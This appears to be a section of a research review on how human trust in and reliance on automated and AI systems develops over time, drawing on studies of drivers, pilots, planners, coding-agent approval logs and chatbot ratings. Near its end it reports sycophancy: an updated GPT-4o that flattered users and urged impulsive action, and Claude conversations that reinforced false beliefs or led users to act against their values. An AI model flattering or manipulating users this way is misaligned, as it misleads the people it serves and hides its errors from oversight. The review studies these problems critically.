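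Each driver saw one of four displays. The basic version gave average estimates for the week and each hour. A second replaced the weekly estimate with daily ones, and a third added a range from pessimistic to optimistic earnings. The fourth showed the same ranges with the caveat that the figures described an average driver following the schedule.

In the abstract of the 2024 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues reported that hedging and finer detail made people more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low. In a 2025 revision, they reported that neither significantly improved reliance. They concluded instead that ranges improved trust and that hedging cancelled the benefit. Anyone who cites the study to support hedged estimates may therefore be relying on a finding that the researchers have since reversed.

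The newer conclusion also needs caution. Drivers shown plain ranges already had more trust before the week began, averaging 4.18 compared with 3.34 for the basic display and 3.37 for the hedged one. The extra growth in their trust and reliance during the week was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.06). Only one comparison between two displays on a single day was significant, with hedging showing lower reliance on day 6. Four displays and seven days allow 42 such comparisons of reliance, so about two would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

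Attrition also complicates the comparison. Eleven of the 12 drivers with hedged ranges reached the seventh day, compared with 7 of the 12 with plain ranges and 6 of the 13 with the basic display. The day 6 result appears to compare those 11 drivers with those 7. If staying in the study is a sign of reliance, as the researchers' score assumes, the hedged display did best. Chen and colleagues could not reach the drivers who left, so they could not ask them why.

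The study's main advantage was that the drivers had real earnings at stake and knew their own trade. They also got more feedback on outcomes than the engineers using Copilot, though it was still incomplete. Their earnings depended on which rides they accepted as well as on the tool. A driver who followed a recommendation to work from 5 to 8 in the evening learned what those hours paid but not what the morning would have paid, so the driver could not tell whether the recommendation was right. Most of the seven drivers interviewed could not remember whether their earnings had differed much from the estimates until the interviewer prompted them.

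A much larger trial could distinguish smaller effects from chance. The registration for *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making* (2025) describes a plan by researchers at the University of Hong Kong to randomise 8,000 taxi drivers in a Chinese city. Even with that many drivers, the researchers would still need to record how accurate each driver's information was.

### Years with a planning system

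A week or a month may be too short for users to learn a system's particular faults. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts described its imperfections clearly but had still come to trust it.

Knowing a system's faults can make it easier to trust. A planner who has learned that a system always underestimates loading times at one depot can correct those plans and accept the rest. Lee and See described this as functional specificity.

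The interviews also showed that attempts to improve the system could harm trust. Frequent changes and inconsistent behaviour made the system harder for the experts to understand and control. Even a real improvement can make a user's knowledge out of date, because the planner who always adds 20 minutes at that depot will now add them to a correct estimate. In the short image-labelling experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a single notice of an update raised trust above its starting level, but the participants did not have to relearn a tool that they used every day.

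The experts sometimes overrode plans they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. Suppose the most efficient plan gives the same driver a third late finish in a week, and the planner assigns the route to someone else. A standard measure of reliance would count this as underreliance, but the planner may trust the system's calculation completely and object only to what it leaves out. Benk and Sokol's hiker, who got an accurate answer to the wrong question, had a similar problem.

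A researcher who saw only how often planners accepted the system's plans could easily misread concern for colleagues as distrust. Asking planners why they overrode each plan would distinguish the two. The options could include a mistake in the plan, missing information, and a correct plan with an unacceptable effect on someone. Without the third option, developers might spend months improving the system's accuracy and find that planners still override it just as often.

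Interviews can uncover such reasons, but they are a poor way to measure how trust changed. People who still work with a system after several years may view it more favourably than those who left, and someone who trusts it now may remember their early doubts as milder than they were. The experts knew enough to recognise many bad plans, but once they had replaced a plan, nobody could observe exactly how the original would have turned out. A study that began when the company introduced the system could have collected trust ratings and samples of the system's plans from the first month.

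### Fighter pilots and a system that rarely acts

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, steers it to safety and returns control to the pilot. This can save an unconscious pilot's life, but a false activation takes control away from a pilot who is in no danger and may be flying low on purpose. Test pilots' trust depended partly on an algorithm that avoided these nuisance activations, recovery manoeuvres that resembled what they would have done themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

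Niedober et al.'s (2014) case study of the system's development suggests that its design and testing promoted well-calibrated trust. The study attributes the system's success partly to close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots. But test pilots see a system's faults and watch engineers correct them, whereas operational pilots receive the finished product and have to accept more of its record without having seen it themselves.

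The US Air Force therefore planned to follow operational pilots as well. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced a four-year study of how their trust in Auto-GCAS would develop, including any concerns and benefits that emerged. This is the right question for a longitudinal study, but the announcement contains no results on how trust changed.

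*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots at a single point in time. It found a strong relationship between how useful pilots considered the system and how much they used it, and a medium-sized relationship between ease of use and usefulness. These results concern acceptance, which is closer to satisfaction and reliance than to calibration. They cannot show whether a false activation reduced trust or whether a life saved in the same squadron restored it.

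Pilots learn little about such a system from ordinary use. Suppose it activates wrongly once in 2,000 flights and prevents a crash once in 20,000. A pilot who makes 1,000 flights will probably never experience either, and false activations will outnumber prevented crashes by ten to one. A pilot who judged the system only by personal experience might switch it off, although preventing one crash could easily justify ten unnecessary manoeuvres.

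Recordings of the aircraft's position, speed and height can help investigators judge afterwards whether it would have hit the ground, an advantage researchers lack with coding tools and delivery plans. A long study could therefore compare pilots' estimates of false activations and prevented crashes with the whole fleet's record. Researchers should also ask pilots whether they have experienced an activation, seen a recording of one or only heard about it, because a colleague's story may affect trust as much as months of uneventful flying.

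### Repairing a robot's mistakes over four weeks

In *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You*, Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes (2024) studied repair messages in a workplace. Over four weeks, 12 employees used a robot that coached them in mental well-being. All of them had used a robotic coach before, so novelty should have mattered less than in most laboratory experiments. They compared empathic repairs, such as asking how the person felt after a mistake, with non-empathic ones.

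On average, participants rated the empathic repairs higher, but individual preferences varied. With only 12 people divided between two groups, one or two of them could have changed the averages a lot. The study also compared the two kinds of repair only with each other, so it cannot show whether either was better than carrying on without comment.

After the four weeks, the users chose repairs in a design workshop for imagined mistakes in sessions from the first to the twentieth. Several wanted an explanation or instructions when a new user first had a problem. For a mistake in a much later session, one user wanted to "cut through the niceties" and continue. Another wanted the robot to acknowledge an interruption but not ask how it had made them feel.

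Axelsson and colleagues conclude that preferences change over repeated interactions. This is plausible, and it fits de Jong's concern that messages lose their effect with repetition. However, the imagined mistakes differed in kind as well as in timing. One was an interruption and another a 20-second silence, so a preference for a shorter apology may have depended on the mistake rather than the session. To isolate the effect of time, the workshop would need to present the same mistake at several points.

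Users of the robot could usually tell at once when something had gone wrong, because an interruption or a long silence is obvious. The robot's software did not always detect these faults. One user described it interrupting for a third time while apologising for the previous interruption. Poor coaching was harder to identify. A question about the type of wood in someone's workbench could lead them away from a more useful subject, but nobody could be certain it was wrong. The study is therefore much more informative about visible faults in conversation than about how people respond to bad advice.

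### Adding a record of errors to a field study

Researchers can check a random sample of the system's outputs to recover some of the control they lose in a field study. In a company that uses a coding assistant, for example, experienced programmers could review some of its suggestions each month without knowing what the original user did with them. The researchers should sample accepted and rejected suggestions separately, because users may reject so few that a single sample would contain hardly any rejected ones.

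Suppose users accepted 900 of 1,000 suggestions and rejected 100. Reviewers check 100 accepted suggestions and find 85 right, then check all 100 rejected ones and find 40 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 765 (estimated) | 135 (estimated) | 900 |
| Rejected | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 805 | 195 | 1,000 |

The assistant's suggestions were correct about 80 per cent of the time. Users accepted 95 per cent of correct suggestions (765 of 805) and 69 per cent of incorrect ones (135 of 195), a difference, or discrimination, of 0.26. If the reviewers had checked only accepted code, they would have found that 85 per cent of it was correct, but not how well users recognised errors.

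The size of the sample limits how precise these figures can be. For a simple random sample, the margin of error is roughly:

margin = 2 × √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ outputs checked]

If a system is 80 per cent accurate, checking 100 outputs gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and checking 400 gives about 4. A company that reviews 100 suggestions can therefore tell that a user who estimates 95 per cent is too optimistic, but not that a user who estimates 85 per cent is. Reviewers will also miss some faults, so a second reviewer should check part of the sample to show how often the two reviewers disagree.

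Telling users every week what the reviewers found might improve the calibration that the study is trying to observe. If the company is willing to introduce regular reviews anyway, it could start them in a randomly chosen half of its teams. The researchers would review code from both halves and report dangerous faults to both, but share their other findings only with the half that has started regular reviews. They could then test whether feedback changes trust, discrimination or both in people's own work.

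## Reading usage logs and approval ratings as evidence of trust

Companies that supply AI assistants can study their users without recruiting anyone, because their servers already record what people request, accept, interrupt and rate. These usage logs include people who would never fill in a diary, and they don't depend on memory. They also capture rare events. An event that happens once in 10,000 sessions will probably never appear in a study of 100 people, but a million logged sessions would include about 100 cases.

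A log of use measures reliance, not trust, and it seldom shows whether the machine was right. Suppose a programmer accepts 40 simple repairs a month from an assistant that gets 95 per cent of them right. Pleased with the results, the programmer starts accepting another 40 harder repairs a month, of which the assistant gets only 60 per cent right. Use has doubled, but the programmer now accepts 18 wrong repairs a month instead of 2. The increase in use may reflect growing trust, but it also means the programmer is relying on the assistant for work it does badly. A fall in use is just as ambiguous, because a programmer who has learned which repairs to do by hand will request fewer.

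### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a programmer. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval, and they can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that both became more common with experience among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced ones. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

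Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures are evidence against the simplest concern, that experienced users as a group stop watching. But they don't establish that people have learned when to step in, because at least three other explanations fit the same figures.

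Cautious users may have left, which would raise the rate of automatic approval even if nobody changed their habits. If 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically, the other 80 never do, and 50 of those 80 leave, the rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Average trust can rise in the same way when dissatisfied participants drop out of a study. The most experienced users were certainly unusual. Anthropic published its analysis 152 days after the sign-up cutoff, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends.

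The loss of cautious users could also explain the extra interruptions. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each step and 21 per cent when they don't, however experienced they are. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, a rise in automatic approval from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions would raise the overall interruption rate from 5 to 9 per cent. These rates are invented, but a shift to automatic approval could produce the whole increase without anyone getting better at spotting trouble.

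The models may also have improved. Most people reach their 750th session months after their first, and by then they may be using a newer model and a newer version of the product. A programmer who approves more because the agent makes fewer mistakes may be no better calibrated than before. Anthropic points out that the longest one in a thousand turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, whereas better models alone should have caused sudden jumps. But those figures measure the length of turns, not approvals.

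Better models alone should also lead to fewer interruptions. Something like this happened among Anthropic's own staff between August and December, when the success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic treats both this drop and the rise in interruptions among its users as good signs. Both interpretations could be right, but the number of interventions alone cannot show how well people supervise.

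The third possibility is that experienced users attempt harder tasks. Across 500,000 sessions, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, so harder work could raise the interruption rate even if users' judgement did not improve. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also notes that everyone starts with manual approval, so some of the shift may come from people changing the default to suit themselves.

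The recorded reasons for interrupting don't show how often users were responding to Claude's mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). Only the first category clearly includes mistakes by Claude, and it combines them with details that the user had left out. The breakdown also covers all users together, so it can't show whether experienced users interrupt for better reasons.

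### Counting the errors that users missed

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know how many errors users missed. If only one explanation applies, that number should depend on which one it is.

| Explanation | Errors the agent makes | Share of errors that the same user misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users learn when to step in | No change | Falls |
| Cautious users left | No change | No change |
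| The models improved | Fewer on similar tasks | No change |
| Tasks became harder | More | No change, or rises |

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 turns contain an error. New users interrupt 50 turns, 25 of them faulty, so they miss 75 errors. Experienced users interrupt 90 turns. If 60 of those are faulty, they miss 40 errors, and their discrimination (here, the share of faulty turns they stop minus the share of sound turns they stop) is 0.57, compared with 0.22 for new users. If only 25 are faulty, they miss as many errors as new users do and interrupt 65 sound turns instead of 25. Anthropic's figures are compatible with either result.

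Users can catch an error by interrupting, by refusing permission, or by testing the finished code. A fair count would therefore treat an error as missed only if it remains when the programmer adds the code to the main version of the program. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of turns, including uninterrupted ones, without knowing how experienced the user was. Researchers could then follow the same users over time and compare new and experienced users who do similar tasks with the same model in the same week.

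The company could test the first explanation by seeing whether people who later left had approved fewer actions automatically in their early sessions than people who stayed. This would not require checking any code.

New product features can also change what an approval log measures. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews each action before it runs. People who choose this setting delegate some of the checking to the classifier, while people who bypass permission checks altogether go without that safeguard. If a log labels both as automatic approval, researchers can't use that label to distinguish the two levels of caution.

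### How planners adjusted AI forecasts

Retail forecasts are easier to judge than code because later sales show how accurate both the machine's forecast and any human adjustment were. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. The retailer was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system, and its planners could adjust forecasts from both.

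Planners generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and they made smaller changes as a system improved. When a system performed poorly, they made larger adjustments if its forecasts came from AI, both in the laboratory and at the retailer.

Results from the two settings differed on whether people adjust AI forecasts more in general. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report in their journal abstract that planners at the retailer made significantly larger adjustments to AI forecasts, but that the type of system had no significant direct effect in the laboratory. An experimenter can change only the description of a system. At the retailer, the AI system arrived as part of a changeover, and planners who knew how the old model behaved had to learn how the new one did. Their larger adjustments may therefore reflect unfamiliarity rather than distrust of AI. The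 stronger reaction to poor performance is better established because it appeared in both settings.

Aloysius attributes the stronger reaction to people expecting more of AI and being more disappointed when it does badly. This is plausible, but a record of adjustments does not include anyone's expectations. The size of an adjustment also doesn't show whether it helped. Suppose the AI system forecasts sales of 120 units, a planner lowers this to 90, and the shop sells 110. The planner was right to lower the forecast but turned an error of 10 units into one of 20.

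Other retail studies have compared human adjustments with leaving the system alone, with different results. Researchers at Kühne Logistics University (KLU) and Eindhoven University of Technology analysed 30 million forecasts from a European grocery retailer. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, human changes did not improve accuracy on average, and planners' optimism made forecasts worse. But in a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, letting merchants override the inputs to an inventory algorithm raised profitability by an average of 4.92 per cent. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because one measured accuracy and the other profit. Together they show why a researcher cannot treat a high rate of overrides as healthy scepticism or harmful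 distrust without checking the results.

### Drivers who learned the timing of an alarm

Partial driving automation controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver still has to watch the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues filmed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot checked for attention by sensing small steering wheel movements. If it detected none, it showed a silent reminder, then sounded increasingly insistent alarms, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

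The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the rate at which reminders escalated fell by 64 per cent from the first week to the fourth. Drivers also began to respond about half a second sooner. Anyone who saw only these figures would probably conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

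The cameras, however, showed that in the seconds around each reminder, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the alarms became a nuisance. The one hint of this in the alarm log was a 26 per cent rise in initial reminders per 1,000 miles.

But the reminders were an imperfect sign of inattention. The drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the 3,858 warnings. Only 72 reminders escalated, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a few people could have strongly influenced the trend in escalations. The cars also ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the study, which makes it harder to attribute every change to learning.

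A related study compared how 29 Volvo drivers, in three groups, drove with and without a system called Pilot Assist. All three groups were more distracted with the system. Two became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout, and *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes this immediate increase as unexpected. This group had newer software, but the researchers had also begun to recruit only people who did a lot of motorway driving, so either change could explain the difference.

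An earlier study, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), found a clearer change over time. Its ten volunteers also drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

A driver may look at a phone out of boredom or because they expect an urgent message, so phone use is not a measure of trust. To calculate calibration, researchers would also need to identify when the automation needed intervention and whether the driver was ready to intervene. Still, the camera footage showed a decline in attention that faster responses had hidden. Frequent interruptions of a coding agent could similarly hide long periods when nobody is checking its work.

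### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. If many alerts are false, controllers might start to ignore true ones, which researchers call a cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect in records of aircraft movements around 495 alerts, 45 per cent of which were false.

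Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not respond to, which would have suggested a cry-wolf effect in a simple response log. But the researchers sorted the alerts into true and false, and found no evidence that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and reaches the same conclusion.

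In a laboratory study, by contrast, about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*). The other 10 per cent took an all-or-nothing approach. If the controllers had responded to 55 per cent of alerts at random, they would have ignored about 120 of the roughly 270 true ones.

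The controllers probably did better because they could check an alert by looking at the radar screen to see where the aircraft were heading. Someone with no other information about an alarm can only decide how often to respond. Controllers complied less with alerts when the conflict was hard to visualise, which fits this explanation. Training and the risk of a collision may have mattered too.

The study cannot rule out a small cry-wolf effect. It had about 270 true alerts spread over a handful of centres, so a few extra missed alerts at one centre would be hard to tell from chance. But the researchers knew which alerts were true, so they could separate sensible non-responses from dangerous ones. Anthropic's published figures on interruptions do not allow that distinction.

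### A flattering update that users liked

Many chatbots let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These approval ratings measure satisfaction, usually before the person has had time to act on the answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward a model during training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

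OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release and gave more weight to the users' response. It later described this as "the wrong call". User feedback was still of some use, as it was among the information that OpenAI monitored in the two days after the full release, when the problem became clear.

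OpenAI's first published explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help, but only if people eventually discover that an answer was bad.

The episode shows that users can approve of a model that its developer considers worse. It does not show how much they trusted the model or whether that trust was calibrated. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and still ask an accountant to check it. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account of the cause is an early assessment, not the result of an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

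### Ratings, false beliefs and regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that Claude users gave low ratings to some harmful conversations and high ratings to others, apparently depending on whether they had recognised the harm. The researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning the conversations could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. To study approval, they had an AI model classify a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

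Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms. In conversations with signs that harm had already happened, approval was above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that was not their own.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". Most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. The high ratings are therefore like the satisfaction of a programmer who does not yet know that a fix failed.

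This is weaker evidence than a study that asked the same people for ratings at the time and again after the consequences were known. The researchers identified some of the harmful conversations by signs of regret, so the low ratings for those conversations partly reflect how they were chosen. The regret also had to appear in the same conversation, so someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude would not count. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a more candid reply.

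The ratings are also weak evidence of calibration. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely fabricated information. A user who wants agreement may approve of it without considering Claude a reliable source.

Even a clear link between harm and low ratings would barely affect an overall approval score. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 720 (0.048 per cent) contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018 per cent) contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. The true numbers are probably higher, because many people would never return to tell Claude what had happened.

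Trends in rated conversations are also hard to interpret. The share with disempowerment potential rose during the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether this came from new models, different users, greater trust or something else. The share may have risen because people had fewer basic failures to complain about. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ratings concern conversations with disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about basic failures. If those complaints fall to 250 and nothing else changes, the same 50 conversations make up 6.7 per cent of ratings instead of 5.0 per cent.

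A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users to rate the same answer twice, immediately and a week later, and by having independent reviewers check the answers that can be checked. Suppose users at first give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of right answers and 85 per cent of wrong ones. If approval of the wrong answers falls to 60 per cent a week later while approval of the right ones stays the same, the most likely reason is that users discovered the errors. The company should then ask the users who still approve of a wrong answer whether they know it was wrong, because some may have forgiven the error and others may still be acting on it.
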